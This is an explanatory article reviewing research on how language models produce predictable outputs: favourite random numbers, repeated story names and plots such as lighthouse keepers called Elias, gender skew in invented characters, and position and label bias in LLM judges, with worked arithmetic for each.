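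One of the six models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering, sometimes for several minutes. It considered digits of π, dice and coin flips, and proposed as many as 40 numbers before settling on one. Its answers were still about as predictable as the other models'. This is some evidence that Ansari's results don't depend on switching reasoning off, but it comes from one small model released in early 2025.

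### Which part of training causes it?

Preference tuning can turn a slight advantage for one answer into a large one, and this could apply to numbers as well as words. It is unlikely to be the only cause, though. Jang and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mistral-7B was worse than the base model at following requested probabilities, even though the model's developer describes the tuning as supervised fine-tuning, with no training on human feedback.

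The test had five parts, including a fair coin, an even choice from 1 to 5, and a request for one option 70% of the time and another 30%. Researchers drew 200 answers for each part and measured the total variation distance from the requested distribution. OLMo-2 has a published checkpoint for every training stage, and its average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures do not show how much preference tuning or reinforcement learning alone would increase the distance.

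More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder had extensive further pretraining, much of it on code, and its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the 0.203 of the base model it started from. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 0.540. Tuning can also improve results on some requests. Llama 3.1 8B's distance on the 70/30 choice fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after tuning.

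Jang and colleagues suggest that the usual training objective causes this repetition. If training scores each answer separately and one number scores slightly higher than the others, a model scores highest by always giving that number. They propose scoring groups of answers instead, so that training can reward variety, but they have not tested this.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

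A tuned model can often state the right probabilities even when its answers do not follow them. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it again chose the more likely option, B, in all 200.

Raising the temperature would not fix this. At the original setting, A was about 2.5 million times as likely as B, and the natural logarithm of those odds was 14.75. Temperature divides that logarithm. To reach odds of 70 to 30, whose logarithm is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, the temperature would have to be 14.75/0.85, or about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B.

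Jang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities, and had an ordinary program draw from them. Over the five tasks, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when the model chose one answer per call. A request for a list of 20 answers also scored 0.03. The lists had nearly the same order each time, which suggests that the model was arranging items in the right proportions rather than making 20 separate draws. (Asking for several answers with their probabilities is also a way to get more varied output.)

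In these tests the prompt contained the percentages, so GPT-4o could describe the distribution by repeating them. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and the model had to supply the percentages itself. Its descriptions had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it answered as 100 different invented people, one call at a time, the distance was 0.46. So the model had some knowledge of how people answer surveys that its individual answers did not reflect.

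Neither test asked GPT-4o to predict its own answers, so Jang and colleagues' results do not show whether it could. For a random number from 1 to 100, a correct prediction would give 42 a probability of about 78%, compared with 1% for a fair choice. In Coronado-Blázquez's study, Microsoft's Phi-4 sometimes added a note, unprompted, that the number "will differ each time you ask for one". When asked in Spanish for a number from 1 to 5, Phi-4 only ever answered 3 or 4.

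## Why do model-written stories share names, characters and plots?

Models repeat themselves even when asked for a story, a request that leaves far more open than a request for a number. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five short prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Just over half of the 20,000 stories contained the word "lighthouse", and 56% of Claude's had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers.

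### Eleven words in 88% of stories

To find the most repeated elements, Hamilton and Mimno had another model list the character names, settings and professions in each story. They kept the words that at least two of the four models used, ranked them by frequency, and looked for a gap between the most common words and the rest. This left 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. The table compares how often the five most common words appear in these stories and in 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit.

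| Word | Share of model stories | Share of Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 0.09% |
| keeper | 48.1% | 0.28% |
| Elias | 26.5% | 0.02% |
| Mara | 16.7% | 0.04% |
| Elara | 13.1% | 0.001% |

The other six words are professions: clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Each appeared in 1.9% to 6.6% of the model stories.

The comparison with Reddit is somewhat unfair, because the models could write about anything, while people on Reddit were answering prompts that supplied a premise, and few premises would lead to a story with a lighthouse. But this difference seems unlikely to account for a nearly 600-fold gap.

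Lighthouses are more widely shared across the models than the names Elias, Mara and Elara. Elias came mostly from Gemini, Mara almost entirely from GPT-5.4-Mini, and Elara mostly from OLMo. Claude used "lighthouse" more than any other model but rarely used any of the three names.

A user who asks for one story would not notice the repetition, just as a user who asks for one number and gets 7 cannot tell that the model favours it. A lighthouse keeper called Elias is a reasonable character, and a human writer could have invented him.

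### Where does the lighthouse come from?

Hamilton and Mimno first checked whether the models were imitating what people write. The 11 words were rare in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. They were also rare in the web text used to pretrain OLMo 3, even in the part that a classifier identified as fiction.

That left post-training, for which OLMo 3's developers have published the data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in it, and only 3.8% of them contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference tuning and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

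The rising shares suggest, but don't prove, that the later stages promoted the lighthouse stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answers in the preference data, which pairs each accepted answer with a rejected one. Preference tuning trains the model on the difference between the two, so if the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, this data would not teach the model to favour them. Since the data is public, researchers could check this by counting the words in the rejected stories too. They cannot do the same for Claude, Gemini or GPT, whose developers have not published their training data.

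Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation, which they have not tested. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and others contain adult content or crude humour. If training also teaches a model to avoid such material, the model might fall back on the safest stories it has seen, including those about lighthouses.

Avoidance alone is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a model only imitated the stories it had not learned to avoid. For the share with one of the 11 words to rise from 3.8% to 88%, it would have to avoid about 99.5% of the stories with none of them. Many of those are ordinary fiction that no safety rule would exclude. Something else would have to favour the lighthouse. Preference tuning could do so, because it can turn a slight advantage in reward into a large difference in frequency.

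### Banning a name brings in another

One remedy is to tell the model which names not to use. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested this and several other remedies on 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. In the main experiment, each story had to include five given pictures or words in a fixed order.

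They measured repetition as the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, have the same name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here cᵢ is the number of characters called i, and N is the total number of named characters. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names, the probability is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99), or 3.8%. With no remedy, the models averaged 7.3%.

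The models were not just copying popular names. In three of the four languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in official name registers. The only overlap was Leo in French, which topped both lists but made up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. Repetition of names that had been common before the ban fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but repetition of other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber with Hemlock, Ministral 3 14B replaced Elias with Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 35B replaced Elara with Zog. GPT-4o made a similar substitution with numbers, answering 37 when 42 was forbidden.

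Overall, the ban reduced repetition by more than three quarters, and only part of the repetition moved to new names. But the new names were often strange. The share of characters in English stories whose names appear in the US register fell from 52% to 20%. The ban also backfired with Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before. In about 200 stories, the model produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names did not significantly change average repetition across models.

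The most effective remedy took the final choice of names away from the model. The model first wrote the story with placeholders for the names. In a second request, it proposed five sets of names and gave each set a probability. Ordinary software then picked a set at random according to those probabilities. This method reduced repetition by 89%, compared with about 60% when the model filled in the placeholders itself.

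Each request was still independent of the others, so a favourite name could keep turning up. Elara remained the most common name throughout one model's run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore had the software keep a count and give each set of names the weight

p × exp(−λs)

where p is the model's stated probability for the set and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Each name's score is its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is larger, and s is the total for the set. Suppose one set includes Elara and has p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, while another has p = 0.2 and only unused names, so s = 0. With λ = 10, the weights are 0.5 × exp(−2) = 0.07 and 0.2, so the second set is now about three times as likely as the first.

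The strictest version rejected sets containing any name with a share of 2% or more, unless every set contained one. It cut repetition by about 95%, to 0.4%, and 44% of the names in English stories were still in the US register. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as just asking for a story.

### New names, same plots

The software picks the names after the story is finished, so this remedy cannot change the plot. The pictures in the prompt probably helped to vary the plots. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues removed them, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They did not test the naming remedy without the pictures.

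Repeated plots are harder to count than repeated names, because two stories can describe the same event in different words. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to give up and turns away. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's reply and had it write 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

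Each of these endings seems natural on its own, since a policeman asked for directions will usually give them. A detail such as the bakery may even seem inventive to someone who has read only one ending. Xu and colleagues think this could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models write creatively, because readers who had seen few of a model's stories would find them more original.

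To measure how unusual a plot event is, they divided each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. For each segment, they cut the story off at every earlier point and had a model write 20 new continuations from there. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a similar event, ignoring details such as names. If pⱼ is the share of continuations from cut j that contain the event, its score is

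Σ 0.9ʲ × (−ln pⱼ) / Σ 0.9ʲ

The weights 0.9ʲ emphasise early cuts, where the model has seen less of the story and a repeated event is more informative. An event that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.69, and one that appears in 1 of every 20 scores 3.0.

An event that never recurs would have an infinite score. The highest score in the paper's example is 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so Xu and colleagues apparently replace zero with one in a million. The jump from 3.0 to 13.8 means a story's average depends heavily on how many of its events never recur. The ranking of human and model stories is therefore more informative than the size of the gap between their scores.

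Xu and colleagues applied the measure to 50 Reddit stories and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored significantly higher. Comparing each model's stories with continuations by the same model could have caused this difference, so the researchers also scored 40 of Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, while the gap between people and Llama 3 was more than 6 points. This suggests that the two models share many plots. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

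Even 20 continuations can be too few to reveal repetition. In one trial, GPT-4 wrote a story piece by piece, and researchers kept the most unusual of 100 candidates at each step. The story matched the human score when they used 20 continuations per cut, but fell 6.4 points short with 100 continuations.

In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese web fiction using a list of 34 plot functions, such as a hero receiving a difficult task or gaining a new ability. They based the list on Vladimir Propp's division of Russian folktales into recurring steps. They had three models continue the same opening five times each. Doubao's five continuations all followed the same seven-step sequence except at the fourth step, which was a loss of memory in two stories and a fight in the other three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 varied the steps more.

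Ma and colleagues conclude that models repeat plots because they do not understand plot functions, but their test does not explain why a model keeps choosing the same events. The best models correctly labelled only 36% of the functions in two short passages. The labelling task was unfamiliar, and people can tell a good story without being able to name its parts.

### How post-training changes theme, emotion and style

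Stories with different events can still feel alike if they share the same pace and tone. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They cut off human stories partway through, had each checkpoint continue them, and compared the continuations with what the human authors wrote next.

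For theme, they measured how far the meaning shifted from each sentence to the next, and how much the size of those shifts varied within a story. The variation is high when a writer stays on one subject for a while and then changes it abruptly. For emotion, they used a classifier to label every sentence. For style, they measured how much the writing differed from story to story. The table shows the results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

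| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in thematic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.52 |

The thematic jumps were about as large as in human writing, but more even. Reinforcement learning after preference tuning added little to this evenness or to the narrowing of style. The change from the base model to supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

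A single model might naturally vary less than hundreds of human authors, so Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. After preference tuning, the continuations varied in style only about 40% as much as the base model's.

Li and colleagues say that post-training moved the model further from human writing on each measure of emotion, but their figures don't support this. The base model was too dramatic, with 27 percentage points more conflict than human writing, and the final model was too subdued, with 12.5 points less, so the final model was closer. It was also closer on surprise and curiosity, and about equally far off on neutral sentences.

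The final model's continuations also varied less with the story being continued. In the human texts, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of sentences in *The New Yorker* and 23% to 27% in the two collections of non-professional fiction. In the model's continuations, that share differed by at most 3.3 points across the three collections. Li and colleagues did not identify which training examples or rewards caused this, and did not test whether readers find the continuations flat.

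### Who are the characters?

Models also default to certain kinds of characters. When the prompt left the profession open, the most common one in the model-written stories Hamilton and Mimno studied was keeper, usually of a lighthouse. Even when the prompt names a profession, the model has to make the character a man or a woman.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred each character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Averaged over all occupations, the share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the US workforce, depending on the model.

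Although women were over-represented in the stories, stereotypically masculine occupations still tended to have a larger share of men. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of men in the stories and compared this ranking with two others, one based on US employment figures and one on people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Gemma 2 2B, tau was 0.74 with the ratings and 0.66 with the employment figures. All ten models matched the ratings more closely, though for GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 and 0.54). The comparison does not show whether such associations also affect a model's decisions about real people.

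Gender can vary sharply by occupation. In *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro made 1% of software engineers and 6% of chief executives male, compared with 80% and 69% in US employment figures. But it made 95% to 100% of butchers, firefighters and construction workers male.

Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for older biases during post-training. They point out that GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But that model is also much older and learned from different text, so post-training may not explain the difference. Reusing names could also contribute, since a model that calls most of its protagonists Elara will write mostly about women.

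The preference for women persists in newer models. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six frontier models to create a US chief executive 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents.

For other jobs, the choice of reference group matters more. If nearly all firefighters in a country are men, a model that always writes about male firefighters is close to the share of men in that workforce but about 50 percentage points above their share of the population. Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who calls such a result unfair must first justify their choice of reference group. They also note that no single invented character can be an error, because the character doesn't represent a real person.

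*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2% between women and men across occupations, with women slightly over-represented. The way the stories were produced may explain why the gap was so small. With the study's method for reducing bias, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. If the gender in each story were chosen independently with even odds, we would expect an exact split in only about four occupations. The model may have been balancing a batch of stories, as models do when they write a list of random numbers in one reply.

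The same study found larger gaps for ethnicity, at more than 10%. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes an earlier study of bedtime stories in which characters had little ethnic or economic variety, even when the prompts specified different parts of the world. It also cites work by Lucy and Bamman on GPT-3, an early model whose stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. A model could therefore include as many women as men in its stories and still stereotype them.

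## How does the order of the options sway a model's choice?

Many tasks ask a model to choose from options that someone else supplies, and the order of the options can change its choice. Developers often use such choices to compare chatbots. In a method called pairwise judging, they put the same question to two chatbots, show both answers to an LLM judge and ask which is better. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the chatbot whose answer is shown first gets an unearned advantage.

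A user can detect whether order sways a model's choice by presenting the options in both orders, each time in a fresh chat. This check, called the swap test, works for any choice between two options, such as two job applicants.

Researchers usually report the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same after the swap, and whether the changed verdicts favour the first or second position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these measures position consistency and preference fairness. It discusses the bias because such judgments can also serve as rewards in training.

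Low consistency shows that a judge has a position bias only if its contradictory verdicts favour one position more often than the other. Suppose a judge picks its verdicts at random, with a 60% chance of choosing answer A in either order. It will contradict itself on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs, but on average half of those contradictions will favour the first position and half the second.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures this surplus as the distance between first place's share of all verdicts and 50%. This distance can be small even when many verdicts change with the order. If a judge chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 20% of pairs, whichever came second in both orders for 10%, and the same answer in both orders for the rest, first place would win 55% of the verdicts. The judge would score only 0.05, although its verdict changed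 for 30% of pairs.

### Why averaging the two orders cancels the bias

The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. If a judge chooses A with probability p, the log-odds for A are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero when the judge is equally likely to choose A or B, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is more likely.

Suppose a judge's preference for A, based on content alone, is 0.4, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 1.0. Then

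A shown first: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)) = 0.80

A shown second: 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.6)) = 0.35

Swapping the order changes the more likely verdict from A to B, because the log-odds for A fall from 1.4 to −0.6. The position bonus raises A's log-odds in one order and lowers them equally in the other, so it cancels when we average the two: (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4. This average is the judge's preference based on content, and it corresponds to a probability of 0.60 for A. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives the bonus: (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.0. We need both orders to separate the preference from the bonus, because log-odds of 1.4 in one order could also come from a preference of 1.4 and no bonus.

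Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that this also works for judges that can declare a tie. The proof assumes that the bonus is the same size in both orders and adds to the log-odds. The idea is older than LLM judges, and *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 paper that added an order effect to a standard statistical model of paired comparisons.

Averaging the probabilities only approximates the right answer. The average of 0.80 and 0.35 is about 0.58, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.31, not 0.4. The approximation gets worse as the bonus grows. With a bonus of 4.7, A would win with probability 0.994 in one order and 0.013 in the other, and the average of 0.504 would almost erase the judge's preference.

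Many judges return only a verdict, with no probabilities to average. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts an answer as the winner only if the judge picks it in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. In the worked example, this rule would give a tie, although the judge slightly prefers A on content. If the judge always gives its more likely verdict, the verdict flips whenever the bonus is larger than the preference, so most flips should occur when two answers are about equally good.

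### The 2023 results

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice, then asked three language models to judge the two answers in both orders. The judges strongly favoured the answer shown first, even though the prompt told them to avoid position bias.

| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
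|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This was a hard test, because two answers from the same model are often similar in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, it was more consistent if the models differed more in ability. Its consistency was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, which were close, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, which was much weaker.

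Consistency also varied with the subject of the question, from 86% for both mathematics and coding to 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. The judges were often wrong about mathematics in both orders, so high consistency did not mean that their verdicts were right.

### Are newer models immune?

Model judges have improved since 2023, but unevenly. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. On their scale, where 0 means each position won equally often, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, and the small Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. The last two almost always gave the same verdict when researchers repeated a request without changing the order, so repetition alone would have made them look reliable.

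Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built to reason before they answer would all score below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. GPT-5.4 was more biased than its cheaper version, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.013.

Two studies from October 2026 appear to disagree about how much position bias remains. Li, Li and colleagues conclude in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are "nearly immune to position bias". Zhang, Meng and colleagues found that when swapping the order of two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, the model almost always chose whichever summary came second.

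Li, Li and colleagues tested how models answer questions rather than how they judge. They used about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. They measured the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for some of the models with thinking mode off.

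| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap in six of the eight tested, but not in DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also say that larger models are less biased, but this is clearest for the smallest model and the pattern is weak among the rest. For example, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than the smaller Qwen3-32B when answering directly.

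The claim that thinking mode makes models nearly immune to option order is based on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 already chose almost evenly among positions without thinking mode, so there was little room for improvement.

A model that favours one position can still show a small gap in accuracy if it knows most of the answers. Suppose a model knows 95% of the answers and picks the first option whenever it doesn't know. Its accuracy would be 100% when the correct answer is first and 95% when it is anywhere else, a gap of 5 points. A model with the same habit that knew 60% of the answers would have a gap of 40 points.

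### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the summaries

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judges compared two summaries of the same news article. There was no correct answer, and the eight people who had rated the summaries often disagreed about which was better. The judges had to reply with a single letter, which stood for one of the summaries or a tie. The dataset contained 1,000 pairs, and the last column of the table assumes that each judge saw all of them.

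| Judge | First place in both orders | Second place in both orders | Other changes | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 671 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 858 |

The other changes apparently came from pairs that were tied in one order and had a winner in the other. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 implies that being placed second adds about 4.7 to a summary's log-odds of being chosen over the first. If two summaries were equally good, the judge would choose the second about 110 times as often as the first.

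The lack of written reasoning may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the same summaries with the same one-letter prompt and were far more consistent. All the judges saw the same pairs, so the differences between them clearly depend on the model and cannot be explained by how close the summaries were in quality.

The task matters too. Norman and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 give short verdicts at temperature zero, but on MT-Bench it scored only 0.041, while its result for the summaries would be about 0.40 on the same scale. The summaries may be harder to tell apart, since MT-Bench answers come from models of varying ability, but the prompts and the kind of text also differed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recorded a position effect of only about 2 points for a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5,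 in a test where each pair had a better and a worse response. Position may have mattered less because the responses differed in quality, or the newer model may be less biased.

Even the direction of the preference can depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position when judging the summaries, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the response shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two models that the claim of near-immunity was based on, had the third-highest position bias of the 21 judges on MT-Bench.

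The two October studies are therefore compatible. One found that thinking helped two models answer questions with known answers, while the other found a strong bias in a different model that judged similar texts without writing out any reasoning. Neither tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same summaries with thinking switched on. That experiment would be simple, and it would be a much better test of whether thinking removes the bias.

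### Does the model prefer the place or the letter?

The second option in a multiple-choice question is usually labelled B, so a model that chooses it too often might favour the second position or the letter B.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses two experiments to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. The first shuffles the letters, so that B can label an option in any position. If models favoured a position, this should spread their choices more evenly across the letters, but the bias hardly changed. The second removes the letters and has the model select the option's content instead. This reduced the bias considerably, which suggests that a preference for particular letters was a main cause.

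Removing the letters left some bias, which varied with the model and the task. For two Llama 2 models, the bias increased slightly on two of the three tests. Their preferences for a letter and for a position may have partly cancelled each other, so removing the letters exposed the preference for position.

Names can have the same effect in pairwise judging. In the 2023 tests, Zheng and colleagues replaced the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in the prompt. The share of cases in which Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and when its verdict still changed, it mostly favoured the answer in second place. Much of its apparent preference for first place had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

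Researchers often measured letter preference from the probabilities a model gives to the first token of its reply, where an answer such as "A" would appear. A model that writes a full sentence might choose a different option. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with written answers and argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust to changes in option order than those probabilities suggest.

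### Order effects in scoring rubrics

Developers can ask the judge to score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. But the prompt often includes a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge has to choose from that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat this as another multiple-choice question in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* and test whether the order of the scores affects which one the judge chooses.

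Because a simple swap doesn't work with five options, they listed the scores in all five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and all five rotations of the reversed list. Across these ten orders, each score appears exactly twice in each place. A judge that always gave a text the same score would therefore choose each place 20% of the time, whatever that score was.

Six open-weight judges departed from an even 20% per position in different ways. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly between positions.

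More reasoning did not reliably reduce the unevenness, which Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured with a chi-squared statistic (values above 9.49 are significant). On a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B's value fell from 151 to 43 when they raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, but rose to 58 at high effort.

The order also mattered when a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as one for coherence and one for fluency. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

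These shifts can change which answer ranks first. The researchers ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once with the scores listed in their usual order and once with the results averaged over all ten orders. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only reflect broken ties, because a judge that scores in whole numbers will often give two of the four answers the same score. But averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias.

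### What could cause it?

There is good evidence that order matters more when the answers are close in quality. GPT-4 changed its verdict far less often when one model was much weaker than the other, as the log-odds example predicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a later study that also found the strongest bias when the answers were close in quality. The 2023 judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so the flips came from answers that differed without one being clearly better. A preference for a position can decide the verdict in a near-tie, but the near-tie does not explain why the model has that preference, or why some models favour second place.

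Zheng, Chiang and colleagues suspected that the cause was either the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text. A model can take the first answer into account when it processes the second, but not the other way round. This difference does not determine which answer the model will favour. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both process text from left to right, yet they favour opposite ends of a rubric.

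The effect also varies with the material. Li, Li and colleagues found that models generally answered multiple-choice questions best when the correct option came first. When the answer was in one of 20 documents, most models did best with that document at the beginning or the end. A fixed preference for early text would not produce both patterns. The researchers cite studies of how position bias arises inside these networks, but did not test a mechanism themselves.

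Uneven letter frequencies are another possible explanation. If "A" is the correct answer more often than "D" in a model's training text, the model could learn to favour "A" when it is unsure. The experiments with shuffled and missing letters show that models prefer some letters, but not that uneven frequencies cause the preference. Adding five examples to the prompt increased Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points, so examples can affect the bias. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, but their results don't isolate this effect. Labels cannot explain the rubric results, because rotating the list put every score in every place equally often.

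A model could learn from its training data to prefer a position as well as a letter. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models and judges, originally put the better answer first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order before using it. A model trained on pairs arranged like this could earn a high reward by always choosing the first answer. It is not known whether developers have trained models on such data.

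Differences between languages are weak evidence that the position preference comes from training data. When asked to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Architecture alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both languages. The model may have learned different habits from Chinese text, or it may be less sure of its answers in Chinese and so rely more on position. Running the swap test on successive checkpoints of one model would give better evidence of where the preference comes from.

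## Can a model that gives unbiased answers still decide by stereotype?

When a model chooses between people, a name or a way of speaking can sway its choice, just as the position of an option can. Its answers to questions about social groups may not reveal this. Bias is explicit if it appears in those answers, and implicit if it appears only in the model's associations or decisions.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard tests of explicit bias. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for QA, asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of these questions. It also treated groups almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions and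 wrote about them with similar sentiment.

### Pairing words with groups

Bai and colleagues looked for implicit bias by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys, and two categories share each key. If someone sorts faster when "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words, psychologists count the difference as an association.

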